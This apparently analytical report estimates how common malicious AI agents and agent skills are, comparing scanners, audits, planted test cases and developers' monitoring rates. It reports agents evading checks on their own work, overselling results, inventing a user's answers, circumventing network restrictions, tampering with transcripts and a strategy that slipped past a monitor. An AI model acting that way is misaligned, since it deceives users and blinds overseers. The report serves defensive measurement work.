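Reviewing a random sample of agents corrects verification bias, and attackers can't avoid review by making their agents look unsuspicious. But random sampling doesn't help reviewers recognize an attack. In a random sample of 30,000 of the million agents, about 30 would be adversarial. If 30% of these are naive, and adapted agents fool reviewers as often as they fool the detector, reviewers will identify about ten. Each sampled agent represents about 33 agents, so the estimate is about 340 instead of the true 1,000.

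The US Internal Revenue Service has this problem with its random tax audits. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) compared the audits with other enforcement data and concluded that they underestimate evasion by the highest earners. A revised version (2025) covers 105,167 randomly selected taxpayers from 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that these taxpayers had failed to report 4.0% of their income. The share was 4% to 5% across most income levels, but under 1% for the top 0.01% of earners.

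Random audits missed evasion by the richest Americans, so this result doesn't show that they were unusually honest. Guyton and colleagues looked at taxpayers who had disclosed hidden offshore assets during special enforcement programs between 2009 and 2012. These taxpayers were disproportionately from the very top of the income distribution, and random audits had rarely found offshore evasion when it was taking place. Auditors also usually didn't examine whether businesses owned by the taxpayer had reported their income correctly, though up to half the taxable income at the very top came from such businesses.

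Their explanation is that some taxpayers pay to make detection less likely. The same reasoning works in the inspection game, where the attacker's expected payoff is g − D × (g + L) and D is the probability of detection. Paying a fixed cost to lower D is worthwhile if the reduction in D times (g + L) exceeds that cost. Suppose hiding costs $5,000 and lowers the probability of detection from 9% to 1%. This saves an attacker with $10,000 at stake (g + L) only $800, but saves one with $1 million at stake $80,000. Sensitivity is then lowest for the attacks with the most at stake. Auditing high-risk groups more often can make this worse, because a higher audit rate makes hiding more valuable.

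An estimate can therefore be roughly right about the total but badly wrong about who is responsible. When Guyton and colleagues added estimates of the missing offshore and business income, total unreported income rose by only between 11% and 29%, but the share belonging to the top 1% of earners rose from 11.4% to between about 20% and 44%. That range is wide because there is little data on the hidden income. They stress that the weaknesses were in the audit procedures of 2006 to 2013 and don't necessarily apply to random audits in general. For AI agents, this suggests spending more time on each randomly chosen agent, even if reviewers can then examine fewer of them.

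### Undisclosed detectors

A company can slow adaptation by keeping its detector secret, but only while attackers can't see the detector's decisions. In the repeated game, Dalvi and colleagues had the simulated spammer learn a simple model of the filter from the filter's outputs, and the model performed about as well as the filter. A company that suspends every agent its detector flags gives attackers the same kind of information.

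To avoid this, a company could use one detector for enforcement and a separate one only for measurement, which would give attackers no feedback. But the company would then find adversarial agents and leave them running. It could limit the harm by running the measurement detector on a small random sample, or by acting on its findings only when other evidence also justifies a suspension.

Secrecy also prevents people outside the company from verifying the detector's error rates, and it can weaken deterrence if potential attackers don't realize that the company is checking. In a version of the inspection game with false alarms, Avenhaus finds that some violations continue if the inspector simply chooses whether to inspect, but that the other side obeys the rules if the inspector can credibly announce in advance how strict the checks will be. A company could apply this result by publishing its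 audit rate and penalties while keeping the detection method secret.

### Independent evidence

A second source of evidence can show that a detector's sensitivity has fallen. Suppose that 30% of the 1,000 adversarial agents are naive, and that complaints from victims identify 20% of all adversarial agents, whether or not they have adapted. The complaints identify 200 agents, and the detector has flagged 68 of them, which puts its sensitivity at 34%. Dividing the 340 confirmed cases by 0.34 gives the correct total of 1,000. This is the same calculation used in capture–recapture.

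It fails in the same way when complaints miss the same agents as the detector. If complaints identify only naive agents, the detector's sensitivity appears to be 90%, and the estimate is again 378.

Several detectors that work alike therefore add little to one. Zhu and colleagues found groups of antivirus engines whose verdicts were highly correlated or even identical, and others whose verdicts were probably influenced by another engine. If ten such engines label a file harmless, that may be no stronger evidence than one verdict. The tax data are a better model because random audits of businesses examined different records from audits of their owners. The business audits found that businesses had failed to report about 20% of their net income, five times what the audits of individuals had detected for this type of income.

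For AI agents, records kept by the services they contact could play this role, but an attack that leaves no trace in those records or in the agent's transcript would still go undetected.

### Planted cases

A company can measure its detector's current sensitivity by adding known adversarial agents that can't do real harm to the population, without telling the people who review alerts. Suppose it plants 100 agents and the detector catches 34. Dividing the 340 confirmed real cases by 0.34 gives an estimated total of 1,000. Because only 100 agents were planted, the 95% interval for sensitivity is 25% to 44%, so the total could be from about 770 to 1,370. This range is much narrower than the bounds without any measurement, and the company can repeat the test every month to see whether sensitivity is falling.

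The result depends on who designs the planted agents. If the designers copy only old attacks, the detector will catch about 90 of the 100, and the company will arrive at 378 again. The detector's sensitivity to planted agents is a lower bound on its sensitivity to real ones only if the real ones are no harder to detect, which nobody can verify for undiscovered attacks. Planting temptations for a company's own agents has another weakness, since some models can recognize a test.

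Harmless planted cases are useful too. Zhu and colleagues made 120 new malicious files from four known ransomware programs and checked by hand that each still worked. They also altered harmless programs with the same tools, which legitimate software companies use to protect their code. When the test included these altered harmless files, it was hard to find a minimum number of engines that had to flag a file that gave a precision above 90% without missing half the malware. With unaltered harmless files, a minimum of between two and 15 engines worked well. Some engines had apparently reacted to the alteration rather than to what the program did, which a test with planted malware alone would have missed. The sample was small, and four ransomware programs can't represent all malware.

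### Re-examining stored records

An attacker can adapt to today's detectors but not to one built next year, so a company that keeps its records can run the new detector on old cases and revise its estimates. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, did this with 1.1 million files submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years. They judged each file by scans run at least eight months after it first appeared, which gave antivirus companies time to learn about new threats.

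Miller and colleagues cite a study that found antivirus products detected 66% of malware within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. These delays distort trends. If the same amount of malware appears every day, a chart of detected cases will seem to fall at the end, because the products haven't yet recognized some of the newest files. Counting each month's cases after the same delay corrects this, provided the products don't become faster or slower at recognizing new malware.

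Later labels can also make a detector look better than it was. When Miller and colleagues trained their detector with labels available at the time, it caught 72% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. When they trained it on the same files with labels from months later, it appeared to catch 91%. No company could have achieved this, because the later labels didn't exist yet. A researcher who used 91% to correct a count from the first detector would underestimate the amount of malware by about a fifth. Later labels are suitable for judging what an old detector missed, but not for training a detector that researchers then treat as if it had existed earlier.

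Re-examination works well for malware because the file itself contains the evidence. A transcript contains only what somebody recorded, and an adversary may be able to change it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) includes models in which the inspected party can manipulate data to conceal violations. Agents in the Hugging Face incident altered parts of at least 96 transcripts. A company can make tampering harder by storing records where its agents can't write to them, but no later detector can find an action that was never recorded. Re-examination is also slow. With the eight-month delay that Miller and colleagues used, a company would not have a revised estimate for December until the following August.

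## Malicious agent skills: estimates from 0.1% to 47%

Skills are much easier to count than agents because marketplaces list them publicly and anyone can download the files. This gives researchers a sampling frame, which the open internet lacks. Even so, estimates published in 2026 of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.2% to 47%.

The highest figures come from the marketplaces' own scanners. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 skills and reported that ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its skills, skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%. The lowest figures come from researchers who checked flagged skills by hand. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) confirmed 131 among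 134,934.

Three other sources give estimates in between. Koc, Rivera and colleagues published ClawHub's automated verdicts on 67,453 skills (*ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026). Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues scanned ClawHub for the security company Snyk and confirmed some of the flagged cases by hand (*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, 2026). The antivirus company ESET (2026) analyzed 900,000 skills.

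| Source | Data from 2026 | Registry | Skills | What it counted | Who or what decided | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March | ClawHub | 18,412 | Flagged | Marketplace scanners | 46.8% |
| Koc and colleagues | May | ClawHub | 67,453 | "Suspicious" or "malicious" | Language model | 38.1% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March | skills.sh | 86,800 | Flagged | Marketplace scanners | 23% |
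| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February | ClawHub | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | Snyk's scanner | 13.4% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March | SkillsDirectory | 36,109 | Flagged | Marketplace scanner | 6% |
| ESET | March–May | "Popular repositories" | 900,000 | "Suspicious" | Not stated | 2.8% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February | ClawHub | 3,984 | Malicious, including removed skills | People, for some flagged skills | 1.9% |
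| ESET | March–May | "Popular repositories" | 900,000 | "Malicious" | Not stated | 0.33% |
| Koc and colleagues | May | ClawHub | 67,453 | "Malicious" | Language model | 0.31% |
| Liu and colleagues | January | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 98,380 | Intentional abuse | Patterns, sandbox, then people | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | By June | Lobehub, ClawHub, skills.sh | 134,934 | Harmful to the user or agent | Language model, then people | 0.10% |

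ESET reports 25,000 suspicious skills and over 3,000 malicious ones without defining either term or describing its review. It also refers to malicious "instances", so it may have counted copies of the same skill separately. Copies are common, making up about a fifth of the 296,389 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded from four sources.

### Two searches with human review

Liu and colleagues downloaded the skills listed by two community registries in January 2026. They called a skill malicious if it did something like stealing passwords or secretly sending data elsewhere, and if the code or instructions pointed to intentional abuse rather than a bug. They narrowed the collection in stages:

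| Stage | Skills | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Downloaded | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched at least one suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Showed suspicious behavior when run | 762 | 0.77% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |

To get from the second stage to the third, the researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, stopping after 60 seconds, and watched for signs such as a connection to an undocumented address. Two of them then independently examined all 762 skills, and a skill counted as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. The registries later removed all 157 skills that met this standard, which gives the labels some outside support.

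The 0.16% is a minimum, because every stage can miss malicious skills. The largest unknown is how many of the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern are malicious. Liu and colleagues checked only about 160 of these, to get 150 harmless skills for a test set, and replaced 12 on which the reviewers disagreed. Even if all 12 were harmless, finding no malicious skills in a sample of 150 is compatible with a rate of 2%. At that rate, about 1,900 of the unmatched skills would be malicious, 12 times the number confirmed. The method's reported 99.6% precision doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the malicious skills in the test set came from the 157 the method had already found.

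Candidates that did nothing malicious during the 60-second sandbox run are a second source of missed cases. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found 8 attacks they had missed, 20 legitimate security tools and 385 skills with "dormant" triggers, meaning code or instructions that take effect only under conditions the sandbox didn't meet, such as running on a company's live server. Scaling the 8 missed attacks up to all 4,130 candidates adds about 80 malicious skills and raises the estimate to 0.24%. Counting the dormant skills as malicious too would raise it to 4.2%.

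An appendix to the paper calls them dormant malware, but this is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. Reviewers did not confirm 605 of the skills that misbehaved when run, and most of those were harmless tools. A random sample of 413 should include about 60 of the 605, more than 30 of them harmless, but the reviewers reported only 20 harmless tools. Ordinary software also often behaves differently on a live server. The 4.2% is therefore better treated as an upper limit for the flagged candidates than as an estimate.

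One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 confirmed skills (54.1%). Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, and all shared 26 identical lines of text. If the registry had removed this publisher before the researchers collected their data, the estimate would have been 0.07%. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found even more concentration, with two accounts responsible for 81% of the 703 malicious skills collected from public sources. The design effect of such campaigns is so large that these skill counts are a poor guide to the number of attackers.

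Etteib and colleagues used a cheaper method, in which a small language model picked out the five passages in each skill that most resembled instructions to act, and a larger one judged whether any was malicious. They compared this with having the larger model read each skill in full. Two authors reviewed 359 flagged skills and classified 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive security tools and 27 as false alarms. The other 121 were still in dispute after the review. The reported precision of 83% excludes the disputed skills and the security tools, and the reviewers confirmed only 36% of all the skills they reviewed as malicious.

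The two ways of reading the skills allow a rough capture–recapture estimate of how many are malicious. The passage method found 109 malicious skills and the full reading found 81, including 59 that both found, which gives a total of about 150. This is probably too low, because the same language model made both sets of judgments and would tend to miss the same skills.

### Flagged by one scanner or by five

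Human reviewers can't read hundreds of thousands of skills, so most published figures rely on scanners. Holzbauer and colleagues compared several. On ClawHub, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the skills it had scanned, the marketplace's own scanner 41.9%, and an open-source scanner from Cisco 16.7%. On skills.sh, the rates ranged from 3.8% to 27.3%.

Five scanners had all examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. The share that counts as malicious depends on how many of them have to agree:

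| Scanners that must flag a skill | Skills | Share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 1 | 8,402 | 31.0% |
| At least 2 | 2,370 | 8.7% |
| At least 3 | 741 | 2.7% |
| At least 4 | 201 | 0.74% |
| All 5 | 33 | 0.12% |

The same scans can therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of about 250. Counting every skill that at least one scanner flags includes the false alarms of all five, and adding a sixth scanner could only raise the estimate. Counting only the skills that all five flag leaves out any attack that one of them can't detect. The estimate also depends on whether skills or repositories (the project folders that hold the skills) are counted. On skills.sh, at least one of the marketplace's scanners flagged 19.3% of skills, but 45.9% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill.

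Scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. Koc and colleagues compared three on ClawHub:

- VirusTotal looks for known malware and flagged 7.8% of skills.
- A static scanner looks for dangerous patterns in code and text and flagged 6.6%.
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and capabilities and flagged 48.7%.

All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. ClawHub's final verdict was malicious for 206 skills. VirusTotal flagged 150 of them, and SkillSpector flagged 14 (6.8%). SkillSpector flagged 48.8% of all the other skills, so a researcher can't use the share it flags to estimate how many skills are malicious.

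A language model issued the final verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, so the verdicts are not an independent check on the scanners. Koc and colleagues have not released any human labels, and they decline to estimate prevalence from these data. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

Differences in terminology don't explain the disagreement. In *Skill or Threat?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated the reports of four scanners on 386 skills into a common set of attack mechanisms. In 79.9% of cases, only one of the four scanners had reported the mechanism.

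A scanner's error rates also vary greatly between tests. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) found that Cisco's scanner caught 91% of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. In the comparison by Etteib and colleagues, the same scanner caught only 10 of 65 malicious skills and flagged none of 13 harmless ones. Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal's sensitivity changed by 66 percentage points depending on which malicious skills they included in the test.

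None of these rates can be applied directly to a marketplace. Cisco's scanner flagged 55% of harmless skills in the first test but only 14% to 17% of all skills on skills.sh and ClawHub, so it must have flagged a smaller share of the harmless skills there. The harmless skills in that test were probably unusually hard to classify, or the researchers used a different threshold.

Even one scanner on one marketplace can give very different results within months. In March, VirusTotal flagged 4,421 of the 12,213 ClawHub skills it had scanned (36.2%). At the end of May, it flagged 5,225 of 65,640 (8.0%). The likely explanation is that ClawHub removed many flagged skills or that the verdicts on them changed. If all the earlier flags had remained, VirusTotal would have flagged only 1.5% of the newly scanned skills.

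### Fifteen suspicious cases out of 2,887

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many alerts were false because scanners examine each skill in isolation. A skill that reads passwords may look dangerous on its own but make sense as part of a project for managing servers. They therefore looked at skills that both Cisco's scanner and a classifier based on GPT-5.3 had flagged, which gave 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository. They excluded ClawHub, which hosts skills without their repositories, and drew a random sample of 3,000 pairs, but could download only 2,887.

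A language model compared each skill the scanners had flagged with excerpts from its repository. Only 15 of the flagged cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The paper's abstract gives this percentage without its denominator, so readers could easily mistake it for the share of all skills that are malicious. It estimates the scanners' precision, meaning the share of flagged cases that are malicious.

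If the 0.52% rate held for all 8,153 combinations, there would be about 42 cases, or 0.02% of the 238,180 skills. This isn't a usable estimate of prevalence either, because it leaves out every malicious skill that at least one of the two scanners missed.

The true precision could also be well above 0.52%. In the 15 cases, the skill fitted its repository but the repository looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in an otherwise ordinary project might not be counted. Attackers can also write documentation that makes a skill look legitimate. Two researchers examined 18 repositories from the flagged set and judged all of them harmless, but with a sample that small, up to 15% of the set could still be malicious.

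### The ClawHub audit

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, tested ClawHub's scanners against human judgment. In June 2026, 61,990 listings had results from all three scanners. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them (39%) and all three flagged 446, so the scanners disagreed on 23,702. The audit used a form of two-phase sampling:

1. Xiong and Zhang kept only listings whose current files exactly matched an archive from March 20, so that reviewers could examine the right version. This left a pool of 276 skills. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of them, and none had flagged the other 154.
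2. They divided the flagged skills into seven groups, one for each combination of scanners, and the unflagged skills into three groups by how much access they appeared to need.
3. They drew 80 flagged and 100 unflagged skills at random, with at least one from each group. Each skill got an inclusion weight based on its group.
4. Two reviewers with experience in software security labeled all 180 without seeing the scanners' results. They chose "flag" if a skill raised a specific concern that deserved human review, for example about privacy or money. Access to something sensitive was not enough by itself.
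5. The reviewers discussed their disagreements and settled on 69 "flag" and 111 "do not flag" labels.

Xiong and Zhang then used the weights to calculate each scanner's error rates for the pool, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model | 61.06% (53–70%) | 81.28% (76–87%) | 67.40% (56–78%) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (17–27%) | 95.38% (92–99%) | 74.84% (57–92%) |
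| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19–31%) | 84.54% (81–88%) | 50.74% (39–63%) |

These rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills, or 39%, should have been flagged. The three scanners together flagged 122, or 44%. About 70 of those flags were correct, and the scanners missed another 37 skills. Their combined result was therefore wrong for about a third of the skills. The flagged share is fairly close to the true share only because the 52 false alarms nearly offset the 37 misses.

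The audit is limited by its pool, which contains fewer than one in 200 of the listings with complete scanner results and only skills whose files hadn't changed since March. VirusTotal flagged 15.5% of the skills in the pool that reviewers considered acceptable, but it flags under 8% of the whole registry, so the pool isn't typical. Applying the pool's error rates to the registry with the Rogan–Gladen formula would therefore give a negative prevalence.

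The other limit is that a flag covers much more than malice. A well-meant skill that sends data to an outside service without clearly disclosing it could deserve a flag. The language-model scanner labeled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and only one "malicious", while VirusTotal labeled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. Xiong and Zhang don't report how many of the 69 flagged skills were malicious, so their sensitivity estimates apply to skills that need review, and sensitivity to deliberate attacks may be very different.

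### ClawHavoc and the 20% claim

In early 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub in a campaign that security researchers named ClawHavoc. According to Koc and colleagues, an audit by Koi Research found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 11.9%, and Koi Research later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeats a March statement by Cisco that the campaign had planted more than 800 skills, roughly 20% of the registry.

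For 800 skills to be 20% of the registry, ClawHub must have had about 4,000 skills. It was that size in early February but grew quickly afterward:

| Date in 2026 | Skills on ClawHub | 824 skills as a share |
|---|---:|---:|
| February 3 | 3,984 | 20.7% |
| March 9 | 18,412 | 4.5% |
| March 20 | 33,399 | 2.5% |

The first registry size comes from Snyk's scan, the second from Holzbauer and colleagues, and the third from a reconstruction by Xiong and Zhang. The 20% claim probably combines a later count of malicious skills with an earlier size of the registry. Guo and colleagues report that the Chinese security company Antiy counted more, 1,184 malicious skills from one coordinated campaign on ClawHub. This may be the same campaign.

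All these counts include skills that ClawHub had already removed or might soon remove. In Snyk's data, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills among the 3,984 that ClawHub had hosted by February 3, or 1.9%. Only eight of the 76, or 0.2% of the 3,984, were still available when the report came out two days later. The 1.9% figure is closer to an incidence and the 0.2% figure to a prevalence.

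The 76 is also a minimum, because Snyk didn't have time to review every flagged skill. Its scanner had found critical issues in 534 skills, so Koi Research's 341 could also be correct. However, Snyk counted copies of the same malicious skill separately if they had different names or authors, which could inflate its count. One party had produced more than 40 skills from the same pattern.

### Why 46.8% becomes 0.16%

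The highest figure is 293 times the one that Liu and colleagues reported. Most of the gap can be traced within ClawHub:

| Figure | Share | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---:|---:|
| ClawHub in March: flagged by the marketplace | 46.8% | |
| ClawHub in May: "suspicious" or "malicious" | 38.1% | 1.2 times |
| ClawHub in May: "malicious" only | 0.31% | 125 times |
| ClawHub: confirmed by Etteib and colleagues | 0.16% | 1.9 times |
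| Two other registries in January: confirmed by Liu and colleagues | 0.16% | None |

Leaving out "suspicious" skills reduces the share by a factor of 125. The other differences, including dates, registries, detectors and human review, together account for a factor of only about 2.3. Individually, they may have larger effects that partly cancel out. One such difference is that Liu and colleagues ran the skills, while Etteib and colleagues only read them.

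ClawHub uses "suspicious" as a warning to review a skill before trusting it. Koc and colleagues give the example of a remote control for Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. ClawHub labeled it suspicious because it could also accept commands through the messaging app Telegram and didn't make this clear. The 5.4% that Pandey and colleagues reported also combines suspicious skills with malicious ones.

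The definition of "malicious" also varies. ClawHub applied the label to a browser tool that promotes ways around CAPTCHAs, although the tool does not necessarily harm the person who installs it. Etteib and colleagues count such tools separately, as offensive security tools. Including the 80 they found would raise their estimate from 0.10% to 0.16%.

### The range that the evidence supports

The best-supported estimate is that about 0.1% to 0.4% of the skills available in large registries in the first half of 2026 were deliberately malicious. The lower end comes from the cases people confirmed. Correcting for the attacks Liu and colleagues found on re-review gives 0.24%. The upper end assumes that all 121 disputed skills in the study by Etteib and colleagues were malicious and that the search found only half of the malicious skills, roughly as it did in a laboratory test. The unreviewed figures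 from ClawHub and ESET, both about 0.3%, fall within this range, though ESET's is hard to interpret without a definition.

A higher figure is possible. If all the dormant skills in the January data were malicious, along with 2% of the skills that matched no pattern, the total would be about 6%. If Koi Research's audit was accurate, ClawHub's share was probably also above 10% briefly in early February. But none of the data support the claim that nearly half of all skills are malicious. Figures around 40% more plausibly describe the share that deserves a closer look, which is about what the reviewers found in the ClawHub audit's small pool.

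The share of agents with a malicious skill could be quite different from the share of skills that are malicious. Xiong and Zhang found that the top tenth of ClawHub skills received 47% of all downloads. Snyk's scanner found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, which suggests popular skills may be safer. However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills with many downloads, and point out that download counts can be faked.

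The registries have also grown since these estimates were made. Skills.sh listed 86,800 skills in March and more than 1.3 million on October 18, according to Gao and colleagues. A new study could narrow the range considerably by reviewing more of the skills that no scanner flags. If a random sample of 3,000 of these skills contained no malicious ones, the upper limit for that group would fall from 2% to 0.1%.

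## Rates from AI developers' own monitoring and tests

Few people outside an AI developer can read its agents' transcripts. In 2026, some developers began to publish how often their own agents misbehaved. These figures cover far more real work than outside researchers can see, but the developers decide what to measure and release.

A published rate measures prevalence only if it describes what agents did in real use. Other published rates may describe what agents did in tests built to provoke misbehavior, or what a researcher predicts they would do in more runs than anyone has sampled.

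### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its employees use. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each agent's actions and reasoning after the session and sends suspicious cases to people. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported that in five months the system had covered tens of millions of transcripts and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity.

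If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, moderate alerts make up 0.001% to 0.005% of transcripts. An estimate of prevalence would have to exclude the many alerts that came from red-teaming, in which employees deliberately try to make agents misbehave, and add any cases that the monitor missed. Excluding red-teaming leaves fewer than 1,000 alerts.

The absence of severe alerts is harder to interpret. The rule of three would put prevalence below 0.000015% for 20 million transcripts, but that rule deals with chance in sampling, and the monitor read nearly everything. The uncertainty comes from its sensitivity. If there were K severe cases and the monitor caught each one independently with probability s, the chance of missing them all would be (1 − s)ᴷ. The table gives the largest K for which that chance is at least 5%:

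| Sensitivity to severe cases | Severe cases compatible with no alerts |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0% | Any number |

Even at a sensitivity of 1%, severe cases would be at most 0.0015% of 20 million transcripts. Finding none is therefore strong evidence against any severe behavior that the monitor has some chance of recognizing. But if all the severe cases share a trait that the monitor can't recognize, it will miss every one, and the last row applies.

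This could happen if the monitor runs on the same model as the agents it checks. An OpenAI researcher acknowledged the concern and said the company checks each transcript several times with different monitors, including older models. Models from one developer may still share blind spots. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own. That is reassuring about behavior that employees notice, but an agent that hides its actions may escape both the employees and the monitor.

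Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, was not monitored. For every 20 million monitored transcripts, up to 20,000 others could therefore have gone unchecked, and finding zero severe cases in the monitored traffic does not limit how many there could be among them.

The result also applies only to internal coding work in those five months. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test, so the attack doesn't contradict the result of zero. But it does show that using that result as a forecast for all of OpenAI's agents would have been risky.

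### Anthropic's monitoring rates

Anthropic published rates for several behaviors in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. The rates come from an automated monitor of the company's internal use, and they cover earlier versions of the model as well as the final one:

| Behavior | Share of completions |
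|---|---:|
| Trying to get around restrictions to finish a task | Under 0.01% |
| Starting other agents with more freedom than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% |
| Clearly dishonest behavior | Under 0.0002% |
| Exposing confidential data without authorization | Under 0.0002% |

A completion is one response by the model, and a long agent run can contain hundreds. The monitor found no clear case of the dishonest behavior in the final version.

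Later system cards give similar figures. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safeguards or gain illegitimate access in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again gave a figure below 0.01%. Both figures are upper limits, so they can't show whether the rate changed. A tenfold rise from 0.0005% to 0.005%, for example, would have left the published figure the same.

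Reported limits for the same behavior can also differ without contradicting each other, since each is only an upper bound. The forum copy titled *claude mythos preview system card* puts the rate of clear cover-ups below one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the same card, gives a limit of 0.001% of interactions for such behavior, which is ten times as high.

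Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a monitor that reads only the model's responses and flags 1.2% of internal traffic. Another monitor also reads the prompts and flags about 1%. A second stage discards 95% of that monitor's flags, and researchers read roughly 50 transcripts a week, which is only a tiny part of the traffic.

Anthropic tested the second stage by planting five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in a day's traffic, and the stage passed four of them on to the researchers. Because so few cases were planted, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is wide, from 28% to 99%. The first stage also flagged two real incidents in which the model mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage discarded both, probably because it concentrates on more dangerous behavior.

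The first stage caught between about 70% and 100% of cases in most tests, but only 32% in the hardest version of one benchmark. Dividing 0.01% by 70% and by 32% gives limits of 0.014% and 0.031%, so correcting for these misses raises the limit at most about threefold. However, the monitor caught about 0% of the transcripts that used the best attack strategy devised by a tester from METR, and no correction can recover the prevalence of behavior that a monitor never flags.

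Anthropic argues that gaps in its coverage are more like a fixed reduction in sensitivity than a weakness the model would exploit. When asked to guess the system's main weaknesses, Mythos Preview didn't mention the real ones. If the argument is right, dividing by sensitivity is a reasonable correction, but the argument becomes less convincing as models improve. The September card describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert tasks without detection, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Sensitivity could therefore have fallen even though the limit of 0.01% is unchanged.

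The monitor doesn't cover training, which Anthropic reviewed separately by having a model summarize several hundred thousand transcripts. Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2% of episodes, it gained more access than it was supposed to have. These rates describe a model that is still learning, often on artificial tasks, so they aren't estimates of how often the finished model does these things.

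### Severe cases in public coding sessions

A 2026 study of 8,600 real coding sessions, taken from the public dataset SWE-chat and the researchers' own agents, found far higher rates. Of the public sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakened or skipped a check on its own work without permission. A severe case of "overselling", in which an agent gave the user a false impression of its success, appeared in 1.8%.

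The researchers called a case severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one example, an agent was supposed to ask its user about a series of product decisions, but the tool for asking returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices, recorded them in a file and presented them as the user's own.

Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed list of criteria. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the best case against each severe finding and decided whether to overturn it. This should have removed many false positives, but at a prevalence near 2%, about half of the severe cases would be false if the judges wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless sessions.

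The researchers refined the criteria on 100 random sessions and a small set they had labeled by hand. A random sample of 100 sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each kind, too few to measure sensitivity. Sensitivity was probably lower for omissions, because the judge had to search the whole transcript to confirm that the agent never did something.

One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit rules for reviewing code. Leaving out that user's cases would lower the rate from 1.9% to about 1%. But many sessions contained no check that an agent could evade, so the rate among sessions with one must be higher than 1.9%. That rate would be more useful to a company that requires review of all its code.

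### Why the rates differ

| Population | Unit | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI's internal coding agents | Transcript | Moderate alerts | 0.001–0.005% |
| Anthropic's internal use | Completion | Getting around restrictions | Under 0.01% |
| Anthropic's training runs | Episode | Gaining extra access | 0.2% |
| Public coding sessions | Session | Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% |

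The difference between counting by completion and counting by session could explain the whole gap between Anthropic's internal rate and the rate in the public sessions. If each completion has an independent probability r of containing a case, a session of k completions has a probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ of containing at least one. With r at 0.01% and 200 completions per session, 2.0% of sessions would contain a case. The share would be lower if cases cluster in the same sessions, for instance because an agent that meets an obstacle tries several ways around it.

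A difference in units is a less likely explanation for OpenAI's lower figure, because OpenAI also counted whole transcripts. Severe monitor evasion in the public sessions was roughly 400 to 1,700 times as common as moderate alerts at OpenAI. Differences in definition probably account for much of this gap. The study counted agents that skipped a required review even if they told the user, and it rated each session by its worst point, regardless of later repairs. OpenAI's monitor flagged conduct inconsistent with the user's intent or the company's rules, and its severity levels may not match the study's.

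The agents, tasks and users differed too. OpenAI's employees may give clearer instructions or work in setups with fewer obstacles. Its monitor may also miss more cases. The published data can't separate these explanations. If OpenAI ran the study's judge on a random sample of its transcripts, and the researchers ran OpenAI's monitor on the public sessions, they would learn how much of the gap comes from the judges.

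Differences between models are just as hard to interpret. The researchers warn against comparing models in the public data because each one worked for different users on different tasks.

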